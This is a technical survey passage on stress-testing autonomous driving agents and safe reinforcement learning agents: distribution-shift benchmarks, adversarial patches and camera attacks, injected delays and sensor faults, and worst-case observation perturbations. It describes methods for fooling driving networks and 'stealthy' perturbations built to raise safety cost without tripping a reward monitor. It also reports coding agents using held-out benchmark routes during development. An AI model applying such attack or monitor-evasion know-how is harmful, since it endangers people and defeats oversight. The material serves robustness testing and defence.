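Agents that read a list of objects instead of images allow a quicker first test, because the tester only has to edit the list. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, edited the list this way and found that their agent had learned to react to traffic cones rather than to a blocked lane. In training, a roadworks site had blocked the car's lane. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the agent still planned a path around it. When they left the site in the car's lane but removed the cones, the agent planned to drive straight into the warning sign.

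### Fail2Drive's paired routes

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, runs this kind of test in closed loop. It has 100 matched pairs of routes in Town 13, each with a familiar route and a changed one, and the routes average 219 m. Its rules forbid training on its scenarios or new objects.

The table gives results for seven learned agents, averaged over three runs. Each cell lists the result on the familiar routes first, then the result on the changed routes.

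| Agent | Input | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 / 24.5 | 39.1 / 31.4 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 / 44.0 | 36.3 / 27.6 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 53.0 / 51.2 | 52.0 / 46.0 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 / 67.1 | 70.7 / 56.7 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 82.6 / 71.7 | 79.3 / 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 83.3 / 75.4 | 78.5 / 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 87.8 / 73.3 | 85.0 / 58.0 |

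The 22.8% average fall in success quoted earlier is relative to each agent's starting rate. In percentage points, the average fall is 15.0, ranging from 6 for Orion to 27 for PlanT 2.0. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an expert program to handle the new scenes. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the changed routes are solvable.

The 17 types of change fall into four groups. The last column of the next table covers the four strongest agents (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) and uses the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low.

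| What changes | Examples | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant appears | Roadworks in another lane, a crowd on the pavement, a child printed on a billboard | −4.4% |
| The reason to brake looks different | An animal instead of a pedestrian, stickers on a stop sign, a braking car without brake lights | −7.2% |
| The obstacle to steer around looks different | An unfamiliar object, a car parked at an odd angle, roadworks without cones | −33.6% |
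| The situation itself is new | A fully blocked road, people walking in the car's lane | −53.6% |

The two middle groups mainly concern appearance. The car needs a familiar manoeuvre, but the usual visual cue is different or missing. In the last group, the car needs behaviour that is rare or absent in its training data, such as stopping until a blocked road clears.

The drop in the last figure reflects both the difficulty of the event and its unfamiliarity, because the familiar route in most of these pairs is an ordinary drive with no incident. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal, by contrast, changes little except appearance. For distractions, an empty road is the right comparison because the car should drive the same way on both routes.

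The agents coped fairly well with distractions, but the scores do not capture the full effect. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on the routes with distractions. PlanT 2.0 also swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line, probably because the mailbox stood where a traffic cone would have been in training. Fail2Drive uses Bench2Drive's scoring, which has no penalty for slow driving, so a distraction test should also report average speed and unnecessary lane changes. The published results do not separate billboards from the other distractions.

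Missing cues caused larger failures. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to zero when the cones were removed from a roadworks site. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero when the main warning sign was missing, although its LiDAR could still detect the rest of the site. Each type of change has only about six pairs of routes, so the score for a single type is rough, but a fall from 100 to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

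The scores made some failures look more serious than they were. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of routes when the signs had stickers or snow on them. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as a violation.

The most striking test put a large wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The scores of all four strong agents fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture, but the picture can't fully explain the failures, because one of the walls showed only bricks and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images. The agents had never learned to wait at a fully blocked road. Measuring the effect of the picture alone would require agents that can stop for a plain wall.

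### Later results on Fail2Drive

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that adding ROSE-Drive, their system of driving skills and safety checks, raised AutoMoT's average driving score across familiar and changed routes from 74.8 to 87.4. On the changed routes alone, it raised the driving score from 69.9 to 85.8 and the success rate from 55% to 87%. It also reduced the gap in success rate between familiar and changed routes from 18 percentage points to 4.

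A likely reason is that ROSE-Drive's skill for passing obstacles measures how much of the road an object occupies and how much room is left, so it doesn't need to recognise cones or a warning sign.

Part of the gain came from work on the benchmark itself, because the coding agents used 68 of its 200 routes to revise the final version. They changed only the code, not the networks' weights, but this still goes against the purpose of a rule that keeps the routes out of training. The version before that revision gives the fairest estimate of how the system handles changes its developers had not prepared for. It scored 81.3, and its success rate was 82%, compared with 64% for AutoMoT alone. On the 132 routes kept out of development, the final version scored 91.75 and AutoMoT alone scored 79.46, but these routes were easier on average.

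A different driving model, BridgeDrive, had the highest score, with 90.3 when combined with ROSE-Drive and 86.8 alone. BridgeDrive's success rate without ROSE-Drive fell from 95% on familiar routes to 75% on changed ones. Agents have improved since April, but unfamiliar scenes still cause many failures in agents without an added system like ROSE-Drive.

### Printed patches against Leaderboard agents

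Fail2Drive used the same pictures for every agent, but Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, computed patterns for particular agents and placed them in the simulated street as printed patches. They tested three agents from the first CARLA Leaderboard (TCP, NEAT and Rails) at two places in Town 2. The simulated attacker knew the weights of each agent's driving network but could not alter its code, positioning data or controller.

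Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three agents. A patch of random noise in the same place did not stop TCP, so the pattern mattered, not just the presence of an odd object. Every patch test should include a random-noise control.

Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane failed, even though they fooled the networks. On a straight road, TCP's network planned a left turn into the opposite lane, but the car kept going straight. Like UniAD's default controller, both TCP and NEAT have a rule that steers the car towards the next target point if the planned direction is too far from it. Wong and colleagues then replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane.

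When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rule, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rule, probably because its steering controller reduced the patch's effect. They calculated that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of locations in Town 2.

The rule did not prevent the stopping attacks, probably because it compares directions, and a plan to stop in the middle of the road can still point in the right direction. Protection against a false steering command is therefore no evidence of protection against a false braking command, and a tester should try both.

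The study used only two locations, so it shows that these attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed. The simulated patches were also easier to read than real ones would be, because Wong and colleagues turned off the lighting effects on them after daylight in CARLA washed out their colours.

### Three image attacks on TransFuser and InterFuser

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, altered the camera images directly. They tested TransFuser and InterFuser, which both combine camera and LiDAR data, and left the LiDAR data unchanged. The attacker had no access to either agent's internal workings.

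The first attack blurred the images, as can happen when sound waves disturb a camera's stabiliser. The second added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The third changed pixels slightly to make object detectors detect objects that were not there. Each attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames a second.

The table gives driving scores for those three frequencies, in that order. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.24.

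| Attack | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.47 / 26.13 / 70.0 |
| False objects, weaker | 23.4 / 1.13 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |
| False objects, stronger | 5.44 / 21.6 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 / 42.0 |
| Coloured strips, low | 12.96 / 12.96 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 100.0 / 60.0 |
| Coloured strips, medium | 69.89 / 100.0 / 21.6 | 100.0 / 42.0 / 70.0 |
| Coloured strips, high | 0.26 / 100.0 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100.0 |

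Only blur shows a regular pattern, harming both agents more when it is applied more often. Results for the other attacks are erratic. For example, heavy strips on every fourth frame left TransFuser with a perfect score, but light strips at the same frequency cut its score to 12.96.

This is probably because each score comes from a single run of one 1,130 m route, where small differences in timing can decide whether the car hits another vehicle and loses 40 points. The results show that the attacks can cause severe failures, but not which strength or frequency is worst. Repeating the clean run several times would have shown how much the score varies without an attack.

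TransFuser also scored near zero in two tests that it failed in opposite ways, which the scores alone don't show. It drove 65% of the route and had 11 collisions when every frame was blurred. With heavy strips on every frame, it moved about 3 m and got stuck without committing any infraction.

InterFuser scored higher than TransFuser in 13 of the 18 attacked settings, lower in four and the same in one. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to InterFuser's safety controller, which restricts the final driving commands. This is plausible, but the two agents differ in other ways, and running InterFuser with the controller switched off would have tested this more directly. The controller also made the car stop unnecessarily, which is why InterFuser ran out of time on its run without attacks.

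Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that checks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from a different route than its training data. But it had been trained on the same three attacks, and the attacker did not try to evade it. The team did not connect the detector to a driving agent, so its effect on collisions is unknown.

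### From a fooled network to the car's movement

An error in perception changes the drive only if it affects the planned path or speed and later rules and controllers don't cancel the effect. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ often misjudged the angle of badly parked cars but sometimes steered around them. On a blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive into it at full speed. A test that scores only object detection would misjudge the driving in both cases.

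A second sensor does not always make up for a misleading or blurred camera image. TransFuser++ hit the printed walls despite its LiDAR, and TransFuser drove very badly on blurred images even though its LiDAR data were clean. LiDAR helps only if the agent has learned to rely on it when the camera image looks normal but is wrong, or if a separate check can stop the car.

Rules outside the network gave the clearest protection in these experiments, but they have weaknesses. A rule that steers towards the next target point depends on an accurate position estimate, and Wong and colleagues note that such rules have also caused errors in ordinary driving.

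For each frame, a tester should save the network's planned path, the command sent to the car and the car's true position. If the plan changes but the command does not, a rule or controller has kept the error from affecting the command. Repeating the run with that rule switched off shows how much the agent depends on it, but the tester should report the complete agent's score.

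## Delays, dropped frames and wrong position estimates

An agent can fail on clear images if they arrive late or if its estimate of the car's position is wrong. CARLA's benchmarks normally pause the simulation while the agent computes, so they don't capture delays caused by slow computation.

### Why a slow agent can score well

In CARLA's default asynchronous mode, the server runs the simulation as fast as it can, whether or not the agent has replied. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* also describes a synchronous mode, in which the server waits for a message from the client, called a tick, before it advances the simulation. The example code in CARLA's current documentation advances it by 0.05 seconds per tick. With that setting, a pedestrian walks for 0.05 simulated seconds between two ticks, even if the agent takes two seconds to choose an action.

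Bench2Drive's standard protocol waits for each decision in this way. Wang and colleagues list the computing times of several agents beside their Bench2Drive scores. UniDrive-WM and SWIFT, their own agent, have similar driving scores of 79.31 and 80.30, but UniDrive-WM needs 2.5 seconds for each cycle and SWIFT needs 0.11 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a car driven by UniDrive-WM would travel 25 m between decisions and one driven by SWIFT about 1 m, although the times come from different graphics processors.

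In asynchronous mode, computing time would affect the results, but so would the tester's computer and whatever else it was running. A better method is to stay in synchronous mode and add the delay in simulated time. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does this with each agent's computing time. If a decision takes longer than one simulation step, the agent skips $n$ updates and the car keeps its old command for $n+1$ frames. With 50 ms steps, a decision that takes 120 ms would make the car keep its old command for three frames.

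Making each simulation step half a second long is not a reliable way to imitate a half-second delay in CARLA. According to CARLA's documentation, steps should not exceed 0.1 seconds, because the physics engine cannot fit enough of its own smaller steps into longer ones.

### How to inject a delay

Suppose the agent decides on the observation $o_t$ from time $t$, and the delay is $d$. The wrapper stores the resulting command and releases it at $t+d$. Until then, the car keeps the steering, throttle and brake values it already had. If a new command takes effect every $T$ seconds, the car's command $u$ is

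$$u(\tau) = \pi(o_t) \qquad \text{for } t+d \le \tau < t+d+T.$$

The command is therefore based on information that is $d$ old when the command starts and $d+T$ old when the next one replaces it. At 10 m/s, a car with a delay of 0.5 seconds travels 5 m before it responds. If it also decides only every 0.5 seconds, it travels 10 m before the next command starts.

Delay adds directly to stopping distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the formula

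$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ the strongest braking and $L$ the delay. With braking of 8 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 6.25 m to stop without any delay and 11.25 m with a delay of half a second. In a bend the heading is out of date too. A car turning at 20 degrees per second turns 10 degrees in that half second.

A test report should state whether the agent's decisions were scheduled serially or pipelined. In a serial test, the agent starts its next decision only when the last command has taken effect, so $T = d$. This imitates a computer that can work on only one decision at a time. In a pipelined test, the agent keeps deciding at a shorter interval, such as every 0.1 seconds, and each command arrives $d$ later, as it would over a slow data link. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, each command is based on information that is at most 1.0 seconds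 old in the serial test and 0.6 seconds old in the pipelined one.

Delaying every reading by $d$ has the same effect as delaying every command by $d$, but delaying only the camera does not, because the agent still receives its current speed and target.

### SWIFT with late commands

SWIFT runs a large video model on one GPU and a small planner on another. The video model updates once a second, and each update takes 941.5 ms. The planner makes ten decisions a second using the latest finished update and current images from six cameras. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues used serial scheduling to run SWIFT on Bench2Drive's 220 routes with three seeds for each delay, for 660 runs per delay.

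| Delay (ms) | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Age of the information in use (s) | Distance before the command takes effect, at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.30 | 56.36 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 m |
| 100 | 75.62 | 52.12 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 m |
| 500 | 50.24 | 16.67 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 5 m |
| 1000 | 11.32 | 0.91 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 10 m |

SWIFT decides every 100 ms in both of the first two rows, so the 4.7-point loss between them comes from the delay alone. The loss is small but unlikely to be chance, because the worst of the three seeds without delay scored 79.95 and the best with a 100 ms delay scored 76.13. In the last two rows, SWIFT also decides less often, so its score reflects both changes.

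With a delay of 1000 ms, only six of the 660 runs succeeded. The constant-speed program, which doesn't use its cameras but steers towards an up-to-date target point, scored 48.57 on Dev10. The routes and the team were different, but the 37-point gap between this program and the delayed runs suggests that steering corrections a second late are worse than very crude ones that arrive on time.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed SWIFT's current images, leaving it with video information that was 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old. Its driving score fell by only 10.8 points, but its success rate in emergency braking dropped from 88% to 62%. SWIFT had trained with video information of that age and still received its current speed and target ten times a second, so it could hold its lane. It mostly lost the ability to react to sudden events. A test that delays only the camera images can therefore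 be far milder than one that delays the commands, even if both delays last one second.

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that closed-loop driving requires a delay of about 100 ms is too strong. SWIFT plans a path for the next four seconds, which a car could keep following while it waits for a new one. In this test, the car instead held one steering angle for up to a second without using the rest of the plan. A fairer test of a slow planner would delay the path but let a fast controller keep following it with current speed and position. The published results do apply to a car whose whole control system waits for the planner.

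### A sharper collapse between 150 and 200 milliseconds

Weng and Yun tested an older agent, World on Rails, which drives from a single camera image. They retrained its image network to accept full-size and three-quarter-size images. CARLA ran in synchronous mode with 25 ms steps and a new camera image every 50 ms. At each delay, each version of the agent drove 12 times, covering two routes in each of two towns at three levels of traffic.

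With delays of up to 100 ms, every version reached the end of the route in at least 11 of its 12 runs. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply and the success rate began to fall. At 200 ms, no version finished more than one run, and between 83% and 100% of the runs had a collision. Twelve runs per version is a small sample, but a drop this large, repeated across the versions, is unlikely to be due to chance.

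SWIFT still had a driving score of 50 at 500 ms. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | SWIFT | World on Rails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's view | Six cameras and about 7 seconds of history | One image |
| Control period without delay | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| Control period with delay | Same as the delay | 50 ms for a 50 ms delay, then same as the delay |
| Delays tested | 100, 500 and 1000 ms | 50, 100, 150 and 200 ms |
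| What counts as success | Finishing without an infraction | Finishing the route |
| Runs per delay | 660 | 12 per version |

The agents probably matter most. World on Rails has no memory from which to judge how the scene is changing, whereas SWIFT learned to predict up to two seconds ahead. The measure matters too, since a driving score gives partial credit for unfinished routes. But SWIFT also had a higher success rate at 500 ms than World on Rails had at 200 ms, even though success was defined more strictly for SWIFT.

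Speed could also shift the threshold. During a 200 ms delay, a vehicle travels 1 m at 5 m/s and 3 m at 15 m/s. Neither team reports its delay results by speed, so readers can't convert the two thresholds to distances and compare them. Wang and colleagues tested no delays between 100 and 500 ms, so SWIFT's performance may also drop steeply somewhere in that range.

A claim that an agent tolerates a 100 ms delay means little without the control period, the speed and the routes. To isolate the effect of delay, a tester could run both agents on the same routes with a fixed decision period and lengthen only the delay.

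Cutting the delay can also reduce accuracy. Smaller images take less time to process, but when Weng and Yun shrank the images and kept the timing the same, their agents ran significantly more red lights. Lane keeping hardly changed, since a lane marking is much larger in the image than a traffic light. They then let the agent use small images on most of the route and full-size ones near traffic lights. In the faster of two timing settings, red-light violations fell to 15, from 42 with small images throughout. To switch image sizes, the agent had to know where the lights were, and a real car would need a map for that.

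### Which delays to test

Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, recommend plotting performance against delay, because control often fails abruptly as delay increases. For a CARLA agent, sensible delays to test would be 0, 50, 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500 ms. Each delay has to be a whole number of simulation steps, so with 50 ms steps, SWIFT's measured delay of 109.9 ms would have to be rounded to 100 or 150 ms.

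Maghsoumi and Fallah also argue that rare long delays often decide whether a racing car stays stable, so they advise reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles, not just the average. This makes sense for city driving too, because an agent that decides ten times a second will have a delay at or above the 99th percentile about once every ten seconds. A tester can record a few thousand decision times on the computer that will run the agent, then have the wrapper draw each delay from that list. Each recorded time should cover everything from the camera to the steering command, because the network's computing time is only part of the delay.

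Here too, researchers need to report whether an agent was trained on the kinds of faults used to test it. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) pairs a slow language model with a fast action network and trains the fast network on slow-model output of random age, so the agent has already practised handling delays before a delay test.

### Dropped frames and missing views

Bench2Drive-Robust, a test from May 2026, includes six faults: delay, dropped frames, missing camera views, GPS noise, wrong speed readings and errors in odometry (the car's running estimate of its own movement).

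A dropped frame differs from a delay because the next frame to arrive is up to date. If the wrapper drops each frame with probability $p$ and repeats the last good one, the chance that the agent's image is at least $k$ frames old is $p^k$, and the average age is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \text{ frames}.$$

At ten frames a second, dropping half the frames at random leaves the agent with an image that is 0.1 seconds old on average and at least half a second old about 3% of the time. This is much milder than a constant half-second delay. Dropping ten frames in a row once per scenario loses far fewer frames, but it is a harder test of whether the agent can brake in time.

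The tester also has to decide what the agent receives in place of a lost frame. A repeat of the previous image looks normal, so an agent that compares successive frames may act as if the car in front has stopped getting closer. A black image is easier to recognise as a fault but is unlike anything in most training data. Because the two replacements test different things, their scores should be reported separately.

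The wrapper simulates a missing view by blanking one camera for the whole scenario. Losing the rear camera may do no harm until the car has to change lanes, so it's worth testing each camera separately in scenarios that need it. If the agent has only one camera, this fault leaves it with no camera images.

### Wrong position, heading and speed

A driving agent often gets its next target as a point $g$ on the map and converts it into a direction from the car. It does this with its estimated position $\hat{p}$ and heading $\hat{\psi}$:

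$$\hat{g} = R(-\hat{\psi})\,(g - \hat{p}),$$

where $R$ is a rotation. A heading error of 2 degrees turns every target by 2 degrees. The effect of a position error depends on how far away the target is. If the estimate is half a metre too far to one side, a target 5 m ahead appears 5.7 degrees out of place, but a target 65 m ahead appears only 0.4 degrees out. Agents differ widely in how far ahead their targets lie, so the same GPS noise could swing one car's steering and hardly affect another's.

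A wrong position estimate can also cause TCP's protective steering rule to steer the car out of its lane, even when the network has planned a good path.

GPS noise, like noise in the robot readings, can be independent at every step or a constant offset, but odometry errors accumulate. If the car overestimates every movement by 1% and nothing corrects it, the position estimate is off by 1.5 m after a 150 m Bench2Drive route and by 125 m after a 12.5 km route in Town 13.

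A wrong speed reading changes how fast the car drives and also leads the agent to misjudge its stopping distance. Suppose the speedometer reads 20% low and the controller aims for 10 m/s. The car then drives at 12.5 m/s and, with braking of 8 m/s², needs 9.8 m to stop, but the stopping distance calculated from the speedometer reading is only 6.25 m. An open-loop test would miss the change in driving speed, because the recorded car's speed doesn't depend on the agent's speed reading.

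### A buffer for Safety Gymnasium

The same faults are simple to add to a robot task. The wrapper stores recent observations in a buffer and gives the agent an old one:

```python
class LateObservations:
    def __init__(self, agent, delay_steps, drop_chance, seed):
        self.agent = agent
        self.delay_steps = delay_steps
        self.drop_chance = drop_chance
        self.rng = RandomGenerator(seed)
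        self.reset()

    def reset(self):            # call at the start of every episode
        self.buffer = []
        self.delivered = None

    def act(self, observation):
        self.buffer.append(deep_copy(observation))
        if len(self.buffer) > self.delay_steps + 1:
            self.buffer.pop(0)
        dropped = self.rng.random() < self.drop_chance
        if self.delivered is None or not dropped:
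            self.delivered = self.buffer[0]
        return self.agent.act(self.delivered)
```

With `delay_steps` at 10, the agent acts on the observation from ten steps earlier. For the first ten steps, it receives the episode's first observation every time. If the tester forgets to call `reset`, the agent starts each new episode with observations from the previous one, which would make any agent seem less robust than it is.

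In the Car Goal example, the car moved 2 cm per step towards a hazard zone with a radius of 20 cm. With a ten-step delay, the car travels 20 cm before a reading arrives, so when the readings show it at the edge of the zone, it is already at the centre and has accumulated a cost of about 10. If the car has also turned by 22.5 degrees since the observation, every object appears one lidar direction away from its true place. On this task, a delay would probably raise cost before it lowered reward, because a car that reacts late to a goal can still reach it.

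The wrapper can also delay only part of the observation. Delaying the 16 hazard readings while keeping the speed and goal readings current tests whether the car can avoid obstacles it sees late. Delaying only the hazard readings is especially useful for a legged robot, because late joint readings may make it fall before it meets any hazard.

Delay also makes a robot task harder in principle, because the latest observation no longer describes the present. An agent would also need its last ten actions to work out where it is now. Maghsoumi and Fallah describe adding past actions to the observation as one remedy for racing cars, but the agent has to train with these actions included. Comparing an ordinary agent with one trained this way shows how much of the lost performance is recoverable.

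A report should give the delay in seconds as well as in steps, because some studies lengthen the simulator's time step. If the agent receives its remaining cost allowance, the report should also specify whether that number is delayed.

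## Worst-case observation errors in constrained reinforcement learning

An adversary looks for the most harmful error in a robot's readings at every step, whereas a random error is about as likely to steer the robot away from a hazard as towards one. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that, for agents trained under a cost limit, errors chosen to raise the agent's reward can be as dangerous as those chosen to raise its cost. The paper predates Safety Gymnasium, so its experiments use Bullet-Safety-Gym, an earlier suite of robot tasks that also keeps reward and cost separate.

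### Tempting policies and the cost limit

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the cost limit. In Car Goal, a policy that drives straight through hazard zones reaches more goals than one that goes around them, so it is probably tempting.

A tempting policy earns more reward than the best safe policy, so it must break the cost limit. In some tasks the most rewarding behaviour is safe, so no policy is tempting. Those tasks don't need a cost limit during training, because ordinary reinforcement learning would find the same behaviour.

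If tempting policies exist, the best safe policy has an average cost equal to the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, a safe policy earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 15, and a tempting policy earns 30 at a cost of 65. An agent could follow the tempting policy in one episode out of five, chosen at random, and the safe policy in the rest. Its average cost would be 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25, which is within the limit, and its average reward would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22, which is higher than the safe policy's 20. Any safe policy whose average cost is below the limit can be improved in the same way.

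This proof assumes that the agent can make a random choice at the start of an episode and stick to it. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved the same result without this assumption for tasks with finitely many states and actions.

If an agent's average cost is exactly at the limit, any perturbation that raises it breaks the limit. Trained agents are rarely optimal, though, and often stay below the limit. In the experiments below, four of the six undefended agents had clean costs of 1.3 or less against a limit of 5. They still failed badly, so being at the limit can't be the whole explanation.

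### The two perturbations

Let $s$ be the true observation. The adversary may replace it with any $\tilde{s}$ in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around it:

$$B_\epsilon(s) = \{\tilde{s} : \lVert \tilde{s} - s \rVert \le \epsilon\}.$$

In the experiments, this means that each reading can move up or down by at most $\epsilon$. The cost-maximising perturbation (the MC attacker in the paper) and the reward-maximising perturbation (MR) are

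$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big], \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\big[Q_R(s,a)\big].$$

The critics $Q_C(s,a)$ and $Q_R(s,a)$ are networks that estimate the total future cost and reward after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent picks its action from the false observation $\tilde{s}$, but the critics evaluate that action in the robot's true state $s$.

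To find the perturbation, the program starts at the true observation and calculates how a small change in each reading would change the critic's estimate. It moves the readings a little in the direction that raises the estimate, clips them back into the ball and repeats, up to 200 times. Liu and colleagues report that this usually takes under 10 milliseconds.

The search can miss the true worst case because the critics are learned estimates. Their values are also based on the agent getting clean observations from the next step on, although the adversary will perturb those too. PPO-Lag doesn't train critics of this kind, so the tester has to train them separately, and poor critics weaken the attack.

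Like independent noise, the ball allows patterns of lidar readings that no real arrangement of objects would produce. A tester who cares more about faulty sensors than deliberate attacks could let the adversary choose a position or heading error instead.

### Why a reward monitor misses the violations

Suppose an adversary perturbs an optimal agent's observations and raises its reward above the unperturbed level. The agent and the perturbation together act as a single policy that maps true states to actions. This policy is called "tempting" because its reward is higher than that of the best safe policy, and it must therefore violate the cost limit.

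Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when task performance drops. A late delivery robot attracts attention, but an early one probably doesn't. Safety problems can be much harder to notice, since there may be no warning until the robot hits something. Liu and colleagues therefore call a perturbation effective if it raises cost and stealthy if it does not lower reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses a more practical definition of stealth, allowing reward to fall by as much as the monitor tolerates.

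The guarantee holds only for an optimal agent, and only if $\epsilon$ is large enough for the reward to rise. An agent with unused cost allowance might gain reward and still stay within the limit.

### A bound on the harm from one false reading

Liu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the extra cost that one false observation can cause. Let $V_C(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ with clean observations, and $\tilde{V}_C(s)$ the same quantity when the adversary alters only the current observation. Then

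$$\tilde{V}_C(s) - V_C(s) \le 2L\epsilon\left(pC + \frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L$ | How sharply the agent reacts to its readings: moving the observation a distance $d$ changes its action probabilities by at most $Ld$ |
| $\epsilon$ | The radius of the ball |
| $p$ | The highest chance, over all possible actions, that the next step brings any cost |
| $C$ | The highest possible cost of a single step |
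| $\gamma$ | The discount factor |

The proof measures the change in action probabilities by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. An error of size $\epsilon$ therefore shifts the probabilities by at most $2L\epsilon$ in total. Whatever action the agent takes, its expected cost on the next step is at most $pC$. In the worst case, every later step costs $C$, which adds up to $\gamma C/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting. Multiplying the shift in probabilities by the sum of these two costs gives the bound.

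With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $p = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ is

$$2 \times 1 \times 0.05 \times (0.1 + 9) = 0.91,$$

and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is

$$2 \times 1 \times 0.05 \times (0.1 + 99) = 9.91.$$

The bound depends equally on $L$ and $\epsilon$, so an agent that reacts half as sharply to its readings gets the same guarantee with errors twice as large. Liu and colleagues also point to $p$ as a reason for agents to keep their distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound gives it little support, since cutting $p$ from 0.1 to zero lowers the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90.

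The bound is loose for long tasks because almost all of it comes from the future term. That term allows for a robot that incurs the highest cost at every later step, even though its readings are clean again and it could recover. A car misled for one step might cross a hazard zone for 20 steps and then drive on normally. The bound would also hold without its factor of 2, because costs are never negative.

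If the adversary alters every observation, the bound for a whole episode is much looser. For an agent within the limit $b$, it is

$$J^C(\pi_\nu) \le b + 2L\epsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p_{\max} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\pi_\nu$ is the agent under attack and $p_{\max}$ is the highest $p$ in any state. With the numbers above, the bound exceeds the limit by about 25 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and by about 20,600 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But an agent that incurs the highest cost at every step has a discounted cost of only 10 or 100, so the bound rules nothing out.

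In tasks with several agents, the adversary can also choose how many of them to mislead. Zhu and colleagues derived an upper bound that grows in proportion to the error $\epsilon$ and to the square of the number of misled agents. Doubling that number could therefore do more harm than doubling the error, but the bound doesn't prove that it will.

### Worst-case errors against random noise

Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lag agents, using a PID controller to set the penalty weight, on two tasks. In Run, a robot earns reward for progress between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. Circle is much like the Safety Gymnasium task of the same name. Each task had separate versions for a car, a drone and a four-legged ant.

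They trained five agents for each combination and tested each agent for 50 episodes of 100 to 300 steps. The radius was 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones and ants. As a baseline, they drew random errors uniformly from the same range. Each cell below gives average reward, then average cost.

| Task | Clean | Random noise | Cost-maximising | Reward-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.9 / 0.2 | 552.5 / 16.7 | 624.9 / 184.0 | 625.1 / 184.1 |
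| Drone-Run | 346.1 / 0.0 | 346.7 / 20.5 | 339.6 / 79.0 | 359.0 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703.1 / 1.3 | 700.1 / 2.2 | 692.9 / 65.6 | 714.4 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 446.8 / 1.3 | 404.4 / 29.6 | 248.1 / 38.6 | 296.2 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.9 / 4.6 | 658.7 / 14.3 | 153.2 / 24.1 | 121.9 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.7 / 4.5 | 184.4 / 4.9 | 185.9 / 67.4 | 232.4 / 80.6 |

Both ants stayed within the cost limit of 5 under random noise, so they would have passed a test that used only random noise. Observation errors of the same size, chosen to maximise reward, raised their costs to 120.7 and 80.6.

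Car-Run shows how an agent with a tiny clean cost can be fragile. Under either attack, the car gained 11% more reward and incurred a cost on about 184 of its 200 steps, probably because it was driving slightly too fast almost the whole way. Without an attack, the agent must have kept just below the speed limit, where it incurred no cost but had little margin for error. Average cost does not measure that margin, but a tester can measure it by logging the robot's speed and its distance from each boundary.

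A monitor that also checked for unusually high reward would have caught this attack easily. The car's clean reward had a standard deviation of about 1, and the attack raised the reward by 64.

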